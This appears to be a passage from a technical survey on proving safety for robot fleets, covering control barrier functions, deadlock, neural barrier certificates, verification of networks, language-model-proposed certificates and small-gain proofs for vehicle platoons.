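A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, each with its own condition, and each robot's motors are also limited. Zhang and colleagues warn that there may be no actions that meet all these requirements. This can happen with just three robots in a corridor. The middle one is at rest, and the outer two approach it at 3 metres per second from 5 metres away on either side. All three can brake at 1 metre per second squared and should keep 1 metre apart.

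Every pair passes the test. The middle robot and each of its neighbours may approach each other at up to 4 metres per second and are doing so at 3. The outer two are 10 metres apart and approaching each other at 6 metres per second, exactly their limit. But the middle robot's share of each condition requires it to accelerate away from both neighbours at once, so its filter has no solution. A central computer could not keep the robots safely apart either, because each outer robot needs 4.5 metres to stop. They would stop 1 metre apart at best, with the third robot between them. The fourth premise, that pairwise conditions combine into a condition on the team, therefore fails here.

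Wang and colleagues fix this with a stricter barrier that always leaves each robot enough room to brake to a standstill. In the corridor, it would have held the outer robots to 2.8 metres per second. If the optimisation has no solution, the robot brakes as hard as it can and waits until one exists. This restores the guarantee, but the filter intervenes more. In a simulation with two robots, it overrode the policy for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary version. Another version, which can relax α when that helps but does not guarantee a solution, intervened for only 2.9 seconds.

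More recent work tries to prove in advance that an allowed action always exists. *SC3BF* (2026) does so for a vehicle with limited speed and inputs avoiding a moving obstacle. It shows that, for any bound on the obstacle's speed, the barrier's parameters can be chosen so that the filter has a solution at every safe state. The filter's action then keeps the vehicle in the safe set, so the filter continues to have a solution. Results for many conditions at once are rarer. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes the theory as sparse compared with the method's practical success, and its own framework covers upper and lower limits on a system's outputs.

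Another approach lets the filter break the condition slightly. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study robots that cross a shared area along fixed, straight corridors. They add a slack term δ to the condition and penalise its use:

dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ

The optimisation now always has a solution. If δ never exceeds some maximum δₘ, then h never falls below −δₘ/γ for a team that starts above that level. The engineer can therefore run the filter with a wider safety margin than the robots need, so any breach uses up only the extra width. Raising the penalty cannot reduce the slack to zero because the robots' brakes have limits. The extra width can be large. Robots with a radius of 1 metre in corridors at right angles need a margin of just over 1.4 metres, but the simulations used 4 metres.

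### Safe but stuck

A robot that never moves never hits anything, and a filter can bring a whole team to that state. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that this must happen to two robots that face each other on a line when each has its goal beyond the other. Their robots take up commanded velocities at once and share the condition equally, with h = d² − D². As the robots approach, the filter limits each one's speed to

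γ(d² − D²)/(4d)

With a clearance of 1 metre and γ = 1, the speed limit is 38 centimetres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart and 5 centimetres per second when they are 1.1 metres apart. The robots keep slowing down and never pass each other, because the filter never adds a sideways movement. Each policy's command is to drive straight ahead, and the smallest change that makes this safe is to reduce the speed. Using a more aggressive controller on one robot changes nothing, because the limit applies to any command.

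Grover and colleagues show that in deadlock, each robot's pull towards its goal exactly balances the push from the neighbours that constrain it, and the team is on the boundary of the safe set. The number of deadlocked arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots. Noise can move a team out of deadlock, but isn't guaranteed to keep it out. Grover and colleagues give a decentralised procedure that provably gets robots out of deadlock and to their goals, and they tested it with two and three robots.

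This weakens the case for proving convergence first and adding a filter afterwards. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts with controllers that reach their target from any starting point, then analyses the resting points, endless cycles and unbounded motions that adding a filter can create. In *FORMULA* (2026), which uses a neural network as the barrier function, four robots with crossing paths stalled in front of the intersection because their formation goals conflicted with the barrier. They got through when a deadlock detector temporarily shifted their places in the formation.

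Wang and colleagues use a traffic rule for the same purpose. Robots that detect a deadlock all give way to the right, so they circle each other clockwise. Random nudges, by contrast, might push two robots the same way and leave them stuck. The rule doesn't help a robot that has no allowed action, and robots may still move without making progress (livelock).

The newest methods try to stop deadlocks from forming. Rostomyan and colleagues build unequal priorities into the optimisation, so that one robot tends to brake before the barrier forces it to. They prove that no deadlock state exists if at least one robot has priority over all the others and every policy's proposed action would make its robot start moving from rest. The order of crossing can still change. In simulation, when the robot with priority broke down 10 metres short of the crossing, the other went first. However, a central computer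 does the calculation, and the simulations had only two robots.

Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, need neither a central computer nor communication. Their robots keep to their planned paths and adjust only their speed. Each has an internal variable z, which speeds it up when positive and slows it down when negative:

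τ · dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(w · e)

Here e is positive if the robot is on course to reach the crossing first and negative if it is on course to arrive later, and its size grows with the urgency of the conflict. The weight w sets how strongly the robot responds, and τ and ρ set how fast z changes and fades. A robot that is slightly ahead speeds up, which puts it further ahead and raises e. In a mild conflict, the term −ρz damps this feedback. In an urgent one, the feedback is stronger than the damping, so a tie becomes unstable and even a tiny difference decides which robot goes first. In tests with six real robots, shifting the starting positions by at most 2.5 centimetres moved one robot from first place to last.

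Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots avoid collisions and clear every conflict in finite time. In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 car-like robots, every robot reached its goal without breaching the safety distance. Central and decentralised barrier filters did worse in the same scenarios, and their smallest separations were on average below the safety distance. A barrier filter maintains that distance when all its premises hold, so at least one premise must have failed in the runs that breached it. Sinhmar and colleagues' guarantee requires every robot to run the same method. Their proof also excludes head-on encounters, such as the one in Grover and colleagues' theorem, and leaves them to a path planner. A learned policy could still choose a robot's route and preferred speed, but not its actual speed at a crossing.

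### Weak brakes and late sensors

The filter calculates dh/dt from a model of the robot, so the proof depends on that model's accuracy. Suppose the two robots 5 metres apart are closing at the permitted 4 metres per second, but their brakes are 20% weaker than the model assumes. They then need 5 metres to stop instead of 4, leaving no clearance. A quarter-second delay before braking has the same effect. An engineer who knew of either fault could compensate by lowering the limit, to about 3.6 metres per second for the weak brakes or 3.5 for the delay.

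The same correction works in general if the error has a known maximum. If the true dh/dt can be lower than the calculated one by up to ε, and α(h) = γh, then h can fall to −ε/γ but no further. For robots controlled directly by speed commands, with an error of up to 5 centimetres per second each and γ = 1, the gap can shrink to 10 centimetres less than intended, so adding 10 centimetres to the clearance is enough to compensate. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses input-to-state stability to give conditions under which a somewhat larger set stays invariant despite disturbances. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) restates Nagumo's condition for systems with disturbances, requiring the boundary condition to hold for every disturbance in the assumed range.

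*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo et al., 2020) allows for noisy measurements with any error distribution, as long as the errors stay within some limit. Someone still has to establish that limit, including for any neural network that supplies the position estimates or the model of the robot. The filter's timing adds another error, because the proofs assume that the filter acts continuously. At 30 updates a second, two robots closing at 4 metres per second move 13 centimetres closer between updates.

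## Training a neural certificate and proving that it holds

The barrier functions described so far are short formulas that people could work out by hand because the robots were simple. If a robot commands its own acceleration, its stopping distance follows from school physics. A small quadrotor drone is harder because its state has twelve numbers, its equations of motion contain many sines and cosines, and its four motors have limited thrust. According to Zhang and colleagues, there is no systematic way to write a barrier function by hand for a team of robots whose motors have limits.

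Sum-of-squares programming, the usual classical method of searching for a barrier function, also has limits. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that it generally works only if the dynamics and the barrier function are polynomials. One of their test systems has two state variables and no term above degree two, yet it reportedly has no polynomial barrier function below degree six.

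Many researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. Training produces a candidate certificate, which satisfies its conditions at the sampled states. Verifying the certificate requires a separate proof that the conditions hold at every state in the region.

### Three conditions, three penalties

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained barrier functions and policies together for a whole team, which nobody had done before. In their method, each robot's barrier function h is a network that takes in the robot's own state and the states of the neighbours it observes. The function has to meet three conditions, and each becomes a penalty that is zero when the condition holds with a margin m to spare:

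| Condition | Penalty at a sampled state |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 at every starting state | max(0, m − h) |
| h < 0 at every dangerous state | max(0, m + h) |
| dh/dt ≥ −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0 | max(0, m − dh/dt − α(h)) |

Qin and colleagues set m to 0.01. Suppose that α(h) = h and that a robot is in a state where h is 0.5 and falling at 0.7 per second. The condition allows h to fall at no more than 0.5 per second, so the penalty is the excess of 0.2 plus m, or 0.21. Training can reduce this penalty by changing the policy so that the robot brakes and h falls more slowly, or by changing the barrier function so that h has a different value or slope in that state. Because one loss contains both networks, training adjusts them to fit each other.

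The value of dh/dt also depends on what the neighbours do, which no formula gives in advance, so Qin and colleagues estimate dh/dt by comparing h at two successive moments in a simulation. A further penalty, with a weight of 0.1, keeps the policy close to a standard controller that heads for the goal and ignores collisions. Without this penalty, a robot could satisfy all three conditions by staying still.

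Training alternates between collecting states and updating the networks. The robots run the current policy, with random actions 5% of the time, and the states they visit become the next training data. A fixed data set would not work because every change to the policy changes which states the robots visit.

The network processes each neighbour separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature across neighbours, so it can handle a changing number of them. Qin and colleagues could therefore train on 8 robots and copy the networks to 1,024. The learned policy took about 200 seconds to simulate 32 drones for 7,000 steps, while a filter with a hand-written barrier function would have needed more than 70 hours.

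The robots still collided sometimes. Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to states outside the training data, where the conditions can fail even though they hold at every training sample. They prove a statistical bound on such failures, but it applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the robots encounter a different distribution when they run the new policy. Repeated rounds of training shrink this difference. Qin and colleagues consider it negligible by the end of training but leave a full treatment to later work.

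### From eight robots to a thousand

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) represents the barrier function as a graph network and trains it on 16 robots. The robots switch between a goal-seeking controller and a learned one that avoids collisions, which sometimes leads to deadlock, and the method does not account for the motors' limits. GCBF+, by Zhang and colleagues, deals with both problems.

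In GCBF+, a robot's graph contains its goal, the other robots within sensing range and the points where its laser rangefinder's beams hit obstacles. One network turns each of these into a list of numbers, and another gives each a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. A third network turns the weighted sum of the lists into the value of h. A separate graph network of the same design produces the robot's action.

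Motor limits make it harder to label the training data. A robot heading for a wall too fast to stop hasn't collided yet, but a valid barrier function can't count its state as safe. GCBF+ therefore simulates the current policy from each state for a set number of steps, usually 32, or about one second. It labels a state safe if the robot avoids collisions for that long, and unsafe if the robot is already in a collision. It leaves all other states unlabeled. When Zhang and colleagues simulated only 4 steps, the safety rate dropped.

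The other main change is to the penalty that keeps robots heading for their goals. If training pulls the policy towards a controller that ignores collisions, this penalty conflicts with the safety penalties, and their sum cannot reach zero. GCBF+ first passes the goal-seeking action through a safety filter that uses the latest version of h, then trains the policy to imitate the filtered action. The filter needs a central computer with access to every robot's state, but only during training. Afterwards, each robot runs a 1.5-megabyte network that uses only what the robot can sense.

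Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ on 8 robots for about three hours on one graphics card and tested it on up to 1,024. They count a robot as safe only if it never collides during a 4,096-step run. In the most crowded tests, more than 80% of robots were safe, so up to about 200 robots collided. In roomier surroundings with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of robots reached their goals without a collision.

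The alternatives to GCBF+ did worse. InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises collisions, got almost every robot to its goal but had many more collisions in dense crowds. Its success rate, the share of robots that arrive without ever colliding, was 44% lower than that of GCBF+ for a car model and 45% lower for a drone model. Hand-written barrier functions were either too cautious or required more than the motors could deliver. Zhang and colleagues also tried the stopping-distance barrier of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt with its emergency braking, which kept nearly all robots safe but let few reach their goals. They suspect the simulation's time steps caused the remaining collisions.

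Under GCBF+, more robots get stuck before reaching their goals as robot density increases, because the method relies on a goal-seeking controller that can't resolve deadlocks.

Zhang and colleagues also flew small Crazyflie drones. Six drones swapped places across a circle 32 times without a collision, and another 8 times around large fixed obstacles. Drones also avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random, and landed on moving ground robots. These are good results for a policy trained in simulation, but a policy that collided in 9% of trials would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 32 in a row without a collision. The learned networks treated each drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, and a conventional controller on board tracked the resulting path. Even a perfect certificate for the point would therefore have needed a limit on the tracking error to apply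 to the real drone.

### What the theorem for GCBF+ requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that one barrier function can certify a team of any size. The theorem assumes three things:

- In every possible state of the team, some policy keeps dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every robot.
- A team in which every robot has h ≥ 0 contains no collision.
- A neighbour's influence on h fades smoothly to nothing at the edge of sensing range.

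If every h starts non-negative, and the robots' actions are locally Lipschitz and always satisfy the condition, then no robot ever collides. While each robot's set of neighbours stays the same, the proof is the usual barrier argument. When a neighbour enters or leaves range, its fading influence keeps h from jumping, so the argument continues from the current value of h.

The claim of "any size" rests on the assumption about every possible state, which already includes crowds of every density. Training establishes much less, because in a run with 8 robots, no robot has more than 7 others in range. In the most crowded tests on a flat floor, 1,024 robots shared a square 8 units wide and each could sense others up to half a unit away, which puts about a dozen in range on average. The typical robot in those tests was therefore in a situation that the training data could not have contained.

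The network also does not fully meet the requirement about fading influence. Zhang and colleagues plot the weights and find that they approach zero at the edge of sensing range, even though no penalty forces them to. But the softmax function that produces the weights never outputs exactly zero, so h may still jump slightly when a neighbour appears.

The certificate in GCBF+ is therefore an unproven candidate, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They call it "difficult, if not impossible" to prove by formal verification that their networks always keep the system safe.

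### Bounding a network over a whole interval

A verifier can cover infinitely many states because it calculates with ranges instead of single values. The vehicle on the sloping road, with dx/dt = −x + x³, is simple enough to do this by hand. Let its barrier function be a network with two hidden neurons:

h(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network therefore computes h as 0.8 minus the distance from the middle, so h is non-negative on the strip within 0.8 metres of the middle. With α(h) = h, the verifier has to show that dh/dt + h ≥ 0 everywhere on the strip.

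To the right of the middle, h is 0.8 − x and dh/dt is x − x³. For x between 0 and 0.8, x³ lies between 0 and 0.512, so dh/dt is at least 0 − 0.512. The lowest value of h is 0. The sum is therefore at least −0.512, which doesn't settle the question. The bound is loose because the calculation combines the smallest x with the largest x³, and no single position has both. Splitting the interval reduces this error:

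| Position (m) | dh/dt at least | h at least | Sum at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | −0.512 | 0 | −0.512 | Split |
| 0 to 0.4 | −0.064 | 0.4 | 0.336 | Proved |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.112 | 0 | −0.112 | Split |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.184 | 0.2 | 0.384 | Proved |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.088 | Proved |

Three intervals cover the right half of the strip, and their mirror images cover the left. The network has a kink at the middle, where its slope changes from 1 to −1. The checks on the two intervals that meet there cover both slopes, so the proof holds for every position in the strip.

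With tighter bounds, a verifier needs fewer splits. On the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so both could be 0.4 at once, and it proves only that h is at least 0. But the neurons' inputs have opposite signs, so they can't both be active. Verifiers account for such links by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.2, and ReLU(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, so the two outputs sum to at most 0.4. This proves that h is at least 0.4, which is its true minimum on the interval.

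A verifier also shows when a candidate is wrong. Suppose the road reaches 1.5 metres to either side and training produced the constant 1.1 instead of 0.8. The sum dh/dt + h is then 1.1 − x³ to the right of the middle. If the training data contained a state every 25 centimetres, the condition held at all of them, with 0.1 to spare at one metre. But it fails beyond about 1.03 metres, where the slope pushes the vehicle outwards although h is still positive. For positions between 1.08 and 1.1 metres, interval arithmetic shows that the sum is at most −0.14, so every position in that range is a *counterexample*.

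Counterexamples are useful training data because they show where the conditions fail. If the next round of training includes a position of 1.09 metres, it can reduce the penalty there by making the policy steer harder. With u = −1.3x, the condition holds on the whole strip of 1.1 metres. If the motors could not steer that hard, that position would have to count as dangerous, and training would have to shrink the strip instead. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a loop in which a learner proposes a policy and a certificate, a verifier looks for counterexamples, and the learner trains on them. The loop stops when the verifier finds a proof or time runs out.

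### How far verifiers reach

In a real system the verifier has more to bound, because dh/dt is the slope of the network multiplied by the speed of the system, and both vary across a region. Vertovec and colleagues put straight-line bounds on the network's output, its slope and the dynamics, and combine them. They use triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes. A straight-line bound takes its lowest value over a triangle at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the result is unclear, they split the triangle across its longest edge and check the pieces. A graphics card can process many triangles at once.

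This method was faster than dReal, a solver that works on the nonlinear formulas directly. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took more than ten minutes. For another system with a network of the same size, the times were 6 seconds and 30 minutes. For the largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the method took 145 seconds and dReal did not finish within the time limit.

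The number of state variables matters more than the size of the network. The systems had between two and four state variables. The hardest case, evidently a four-variable cart that balances a pole, took 36 minutes and 3 million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. A grid with about 42 divisions per variable would have as many regions.

The 8 robots used to train GCBF+ together have 32 state variables in the simplest model with acceleration, excluding goals and obstacles. If a verifier divided each variable's range into 42 parts, it would have about 10^52 regions to check. This estimate is crude because verifiers split regions only where necessary, and a certificate for one robot needn't depend on the whole team.

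Vertovec and colleagues verify that at every state in the certified set, some allowed action meets the condition. This is what a safety filter needs, but it doesn't prove that a learned policy running without a filter would choose such an action.

Another approach builds the proof into training. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. They divide the state space into triangles with data points at the corners, and an optimiser chooses the barrier function's value at each corner. The condition at the corners includes a safety margin, based on a Lipschitz constant, which ensures that the barrier condition holds throughout each triangle. Any solution is therefore valid everywhere, and no separate verifier is needed. The method needs only samples of single steps and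 a known limit on how sharply the dynamics vary, not the equations of motion. They demonstrate it on two-dimensional systems.

### Certificates written by language models

A short formula is much easier to verify than a neural network. Language models are trained on a lot of control theory, so they can suggest formulas that an engineer might try, and a wrong suggestion does no harm if a reliable program checks it.

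*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can find barrier functions for 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model also had to write the policy. The software looks up a similar problem it has already solved, asks the model for a barrier function and tests the answer on 5,000 sampled states. Candidates that pass go to a solver, which searches for a proof or a counterexample, and the model revises its answer if the proof fails. This method solved 90 of the 100 problems with Claude Sonnet 4 and 46 with ChatGPT-4o, both of which are now several generations old. A single prompt solved 41 and 17, respectively.

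Many of the model's answers are simple. For a four-variable system with a sine in its dynamics, it wrote a policy that pushes every variable back towards zero and a barrier function that limits the sum of the variables' squares to 4. Because the model wrote the policy itself, it could write one that made the proof easy.

Some solvers don't accept sines or cosines, so the software in *BarrierBench* sometimes replaces them with polynomial approximations, and the proof then covers a slightly different system. Other solvers return answers that are correct only up to a small tolerance. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by passing the difficult conditions to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

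One of their examples has two state variables and a cosine in its dynamics. The language model proposed a policy and the barrier function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which left four statements to prove: the policy stays within the motors' limits, h is non-negative at every starting state, h is negative at every unsafe state, and h rises everywhere on the boundary of the certified set. Solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains the cosine, and the only solver that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then tried to prove it in Lean. Its first two attempts failed, one because of a wrong lemma name, but it used the error messages to write a third, which proves that h rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary.

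*LLM2Cert* verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems. The proofs consisted of 296 statements, of which solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43. Lean mattered most for systems that contain non-polynomial functions. Solvers alone could confirm 18 of the 40 certificates for these systems, while solvers and Lean together confirmed all 40.

Cao and colleagues also examined the output of five earlier methods, which could handle 51 of the systems. By their own standards, these methods had verified certificates for 19. Cao and colleagues rechecked those certificates against the exact conditions, with no tolerance and no excluded region: 11 held, four failed and four remained undecided. All four certificates from the method of Vertovec and colleagues held. "Verified" can therefore mean different things in different papers, so it is worth checking which conditions the software proved.

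For learned fleets, the main limitation is that these policies are formulas too, so a proof about a policy that a language model wrote doesn't carry over to a neural network that drives better. The method could still help a fleet indirectly by supplying a verified barrier function for a filter around the neural policy, if the filter problem is small enough to solve. Of the 105 systems, 25 have five or more state variables, and *LLM2Cert* verified 8 of the 14 that Cao and colleagues built specifically to have many variables.

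### Checking only the states ahead

A robot visits a tiny part of its state space, so most of the work in a complete proof concerns states that never occur. Henzinger and colleagues propose verifying the certificate while the system runs. At regular intervals, a monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could soon reach, and a verifier checks the certificate's conditions only in that region. If the check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as an emergency stop. Their version for ReLU barrier functions uses the fact that the network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. They tried it on a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

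Suppose that a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. Each check must finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the next 2.2 seconds, which allows 0.1 seconds for the check itself and 0.1 seconds for the wait until the next result. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a positive result always guarantees that the certificate holds for at least the next 2 seconds.

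They illustrate the saving by comparing a grid over the whole state space, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables, with a grid along one trajectory, which doesn't. The real saving is smaller because the trajectory isn't known in advance. The monitor must instead check a region that is small but has as many dimensions as the state space, so the work still grows steeply with each added variable.

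The monitor works without access to the policy, which suits neural networks and policies that belong to another company. It needs a limit on how far the system can move, and for a fleet that limit must cover every nearby robot. The fail-safe must also work from wherever the check fails, even if an approaching robot doesn't brake.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after nearly every step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The result also depends on the order of the steps. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics cards may add numbers in different orders on different runs, so the same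 network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Rounding can affect a certificate at two points. Rounding errors in the verifier may make it report a bound just above zero when the true value is just below. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and a Lean proof of an exact formula avoids the problem. But the network or formula also makes rounding errors when it runs on the robot, and a proof about real numbers doesn't cover those errors.

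An engineer can allow for rounding error in a barrier function by proving its condition with some margin. In the road example, the smallest proved bound was 0.088. A single rounding error in a 32-bit number near 1 is at most about 0.00000006, more than a million times smaller. A large network performs many more operations, so the engineer has to add up their worst-case rounding errors and use a margin that covers the total.

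A Lyapunov function leaves less room for error, because both the function and its rate of change shrink to zero at the target. On the sloping road, V = x²/2 falls at a rate of only about 0.000001 when the vehicle is a millimetre from the middle. Close enough to the target, the rounding error is larger than the decrease the verifier has to confirm. This is one reason many verifiers leave out a small region around the target, a compromise that Cao and colleagues criticise. A proof that leaves out this region can still show that the vehicle gets to within a millimetre of the middle and stays close, which is enough for most robots.

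Rounding errors become far larger when engineers compress a network to fit on a small robot, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The robot then in effect runs a different network from the one in the proof, so the verifier should check the compressed version.

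## From one agent's certificate to a fleet of any size

A platoon of 50 vehicles has at least 100 state variables, since each vehicle has a spacing and a speed. That is far too many for a verifier to check one Lyapunov function for the whole platoon. A vehicle and the one ahead of it together have only four, which a verifier can handle.

Engineers would therefore like to prove something about each agent and its neighbours, then combine those proofs into one for the whole fleet. Until recently, few neural certificates allowed this. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023) note in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* that earlier work mostly covered single systems with up to ten state variables, or teams whose members don't affect each other's motion.

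### Stable alone, unstable together

A separate stability proof for each agent is not enough. Mironchenko's counterexample used a nonlinear system, but the same thing happens with two robots that carry a load between them and follow a very simple rule. At each step, each robot keeps 0.6 of its own position error and picks up 0.5 of the other's:

x₁ becomes 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂

x₂ becomes 0.6x₂ + 0.5x₁

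If one robot stays exactly in place, the other's error shrinks by 40% at every step. But if both start 1 centimetre off in the same direction, they are 1.1 centimetres off after one step and 117 centimetres off after fifty. If they start 1 centimetre off in opposite directions, their influences nearly cancel and both errors fall to a tenth of a centimetre in one step. The pair would look very stable in a test that started from opposite errors.

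If each robot picked up only 0.3 of the other's error, the worst error pattern would shrink by 10% per step. Whether errors shrink depends on how much of each other's error the agents pick up, so the proof has to account for it.

### One function per agent and a table of gains

A *vector Lyapunov function* gives each agent i its own function Vᵢ, which is zero at that agent's target and grows with its error. A table of gains goes with it. The gain γᵢⱼ limits how much of agent j's value can pass into agent i's value in one step. The condition on each agent is

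next Vᵢ ≤ (sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ over agent i and its neighbours) + ψ|dᵢ|

where dᵢ is the disturbance that acts on agent i and ψ limits its effect. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, Vᵢ may rise for a while, as long as the neighbours' values are large enough to account for the rise.

The *small-gain condition* requires every row of the table to sum to at most 1 − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The condition has several forms, and *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) explains the name by noting that its own version holds whenever the gains are small enough. The row-sum version comes from *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The proof tracks M, the largest value in the fleet, and has three steps.

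1. No Vⱼ is larger than M, and no gain is negative. Replacing every Vⱼ by M can therefore only raise the right-hand side, so each agent's next value is at most its row sum times M, plus the largest disturbance term D.
2. Every row sum is at most 1 − ε, so the next M is at most (1 − ε)M + D.
3. Repeating this k times gives M ≤ (1 − ε)^k M₀ + D/ε, where M₀ is the starting value.

This bound is a form of input-to-state stability that does not depend on the number of agents, so it does not weaken as the fleet grows. Zhou and colleagues use it as their definition of *string stability*, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from agent to agent. Like the gap between the highest and lowest values in the consensus proofs, M depends only on the most extreme agents, so there is no need to write down or check a function of the joint state.

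The three steps apply only while every agent stays in the region where its condition holds, so the verified region must contain all states with values up to M₀ or D/ε, whichever is larger. If the bound is 50 centimetres and the verifier checked errors only up to 30 centimetres, the proof fails.

### A disturbance that travels down a platoon

In a simple platoon, each vehicle responds only to the one ahead. Let V be a vehicle's spacing error in metres, with a gain of 0.6 on its own error and 0.3 on its predecessor's. The row sum is 0.9, so ε is 0.1. If gusts and sensor noise add at most 0.05 metres to each vehicle's error at every step, no error settles above 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 metres, however many vehicles the platoon has.

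The bound is also tight for long platoons. In the worst case the inequality allows, the lead vehicle's error settles at 12.5 centimetres, the second vehicle's at 22 centimetres and the tenth's at 47 centimetres. The errors of later vehicles approach 50 centimetres.

Raising the predecessor gain to 0.5 makes the row sum 1.1. Influence still runs only backwards along the platoon, so any platoon of fixed length settles. But each vehicle's worst-case error, V, now settles where V equals 0.6V plus 0.5 times its predecessor's error, which makes V 1.25 times the predecessor's error. Over twenty vehicles, this multiplies the bound by about 87. If only the lead vehicle is exposed to gusts and has an error of 12.5 centimetres, the bound for the vehicle twenty places behind it is 10.8 metres. With a predecessor gain of 0.3, that bound would be 0.4 millimetres.

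A trial with a few vehicles could easily miss this. Over four followers, the worst-case error grows by a factor of only 2.4, and each vehicle passes any stability test when tested alone. However, these are bounds, and real vehicles may do better. This proof doesn't apply when a row sum exceeds one, but the platoon won't necessarily fail.

### Copying a certificate from five trucks to any number

Zhang and colleagues use a related condition in continuous time. An agent's V must fall at a set rate whenever it is at least χ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j, where χ(a) is always less than a. With χ(a) = 0.9a, a truck with V = 1 must reduce it if its neighbours are at 1.1, because 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. If one neighbour is at 2, the truck's V may rise. The truck with the largest V in the fleet must always reduce it, so the maximum falls, much as in the row-sum proof.

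Zhang and colleagues proved that it is enough to compare each agent with its neighbours, rather than with the entire network as in earlier theory, so a certificate can be reused. Their example is a line of trucks that should spread out evenly, where each truck measures only the gaps in front of and behind it. The designer trains five trucks, with the middle three sharing one policy and one Lyapunov function. In a longer line, the front and rear trucks use the policies and Lyapunov functions of the front and rear trucks in the original five, and all the others use the shared middle ones. Every neighbourhood in the long line already occurs in the short one, so there is no new condition to check.

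The method worked in simulations of truck, drone and power-grid networks with up to 100 subsystems. On large networks, it cut tracking errors by up to 75% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorem concerns errors that die out when nothing disturbs the fleet, and does not limit how much a continuing disturbance grows as it passes down the line.

### Verifying a platoon of fifty

Zhou and colleagues aim to prove that stronger property for neural policies. Each agent has a neural Lyapunov function, and training adjusts the gain table along with the networks. The software keeps all gains non-negative, sets them to zero between agents that don't affect each other, and rescales every row to sum to 1 − ε. The small-gain condition then holds automatically, so training only has to make each agent's inequality hold. Another penalty keeps the policy close to the designer's initial policy.

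A verifier then searches for counterexamples, as in the loop that Henzinger and colleagues describe. Each counterexample goes into the training data along with 20 slightly shifted copies. The platoon needed two rounds, a drone formation needed three, and a small power grid needed six.

If the agents' equations of motion are unknown, a neural network trained on data can replace them, but the verifier must then leave a margin for the network's errors. If the network can misplace a vehicle by 1 centimetre, and V changes at most twice as fast as the vehicle's state, the margin must be at least 2 centimetres. The largest possible error comes from measuring the error on a grid of states and using Lipschitz constants to bound it between grid points. Twelve numbers describe the combined state of a drone and the drone it follows, so testing ten values of each would take 10^12 measurements.

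To save time, the software verifies only one agent of each kind and reuses the result for the others. A run that took more than four hours counted as a failure:

| System | Agents | Training and verifying everything | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Platoon | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,108 s |
| Drones | 6 | over 4 hours | 1,200 s |
| Drones | 20 | over 4 hours | 1,210 s |
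| Power grid | 10 | over 4 hours | 920 s |
| Power grid | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,051 s |

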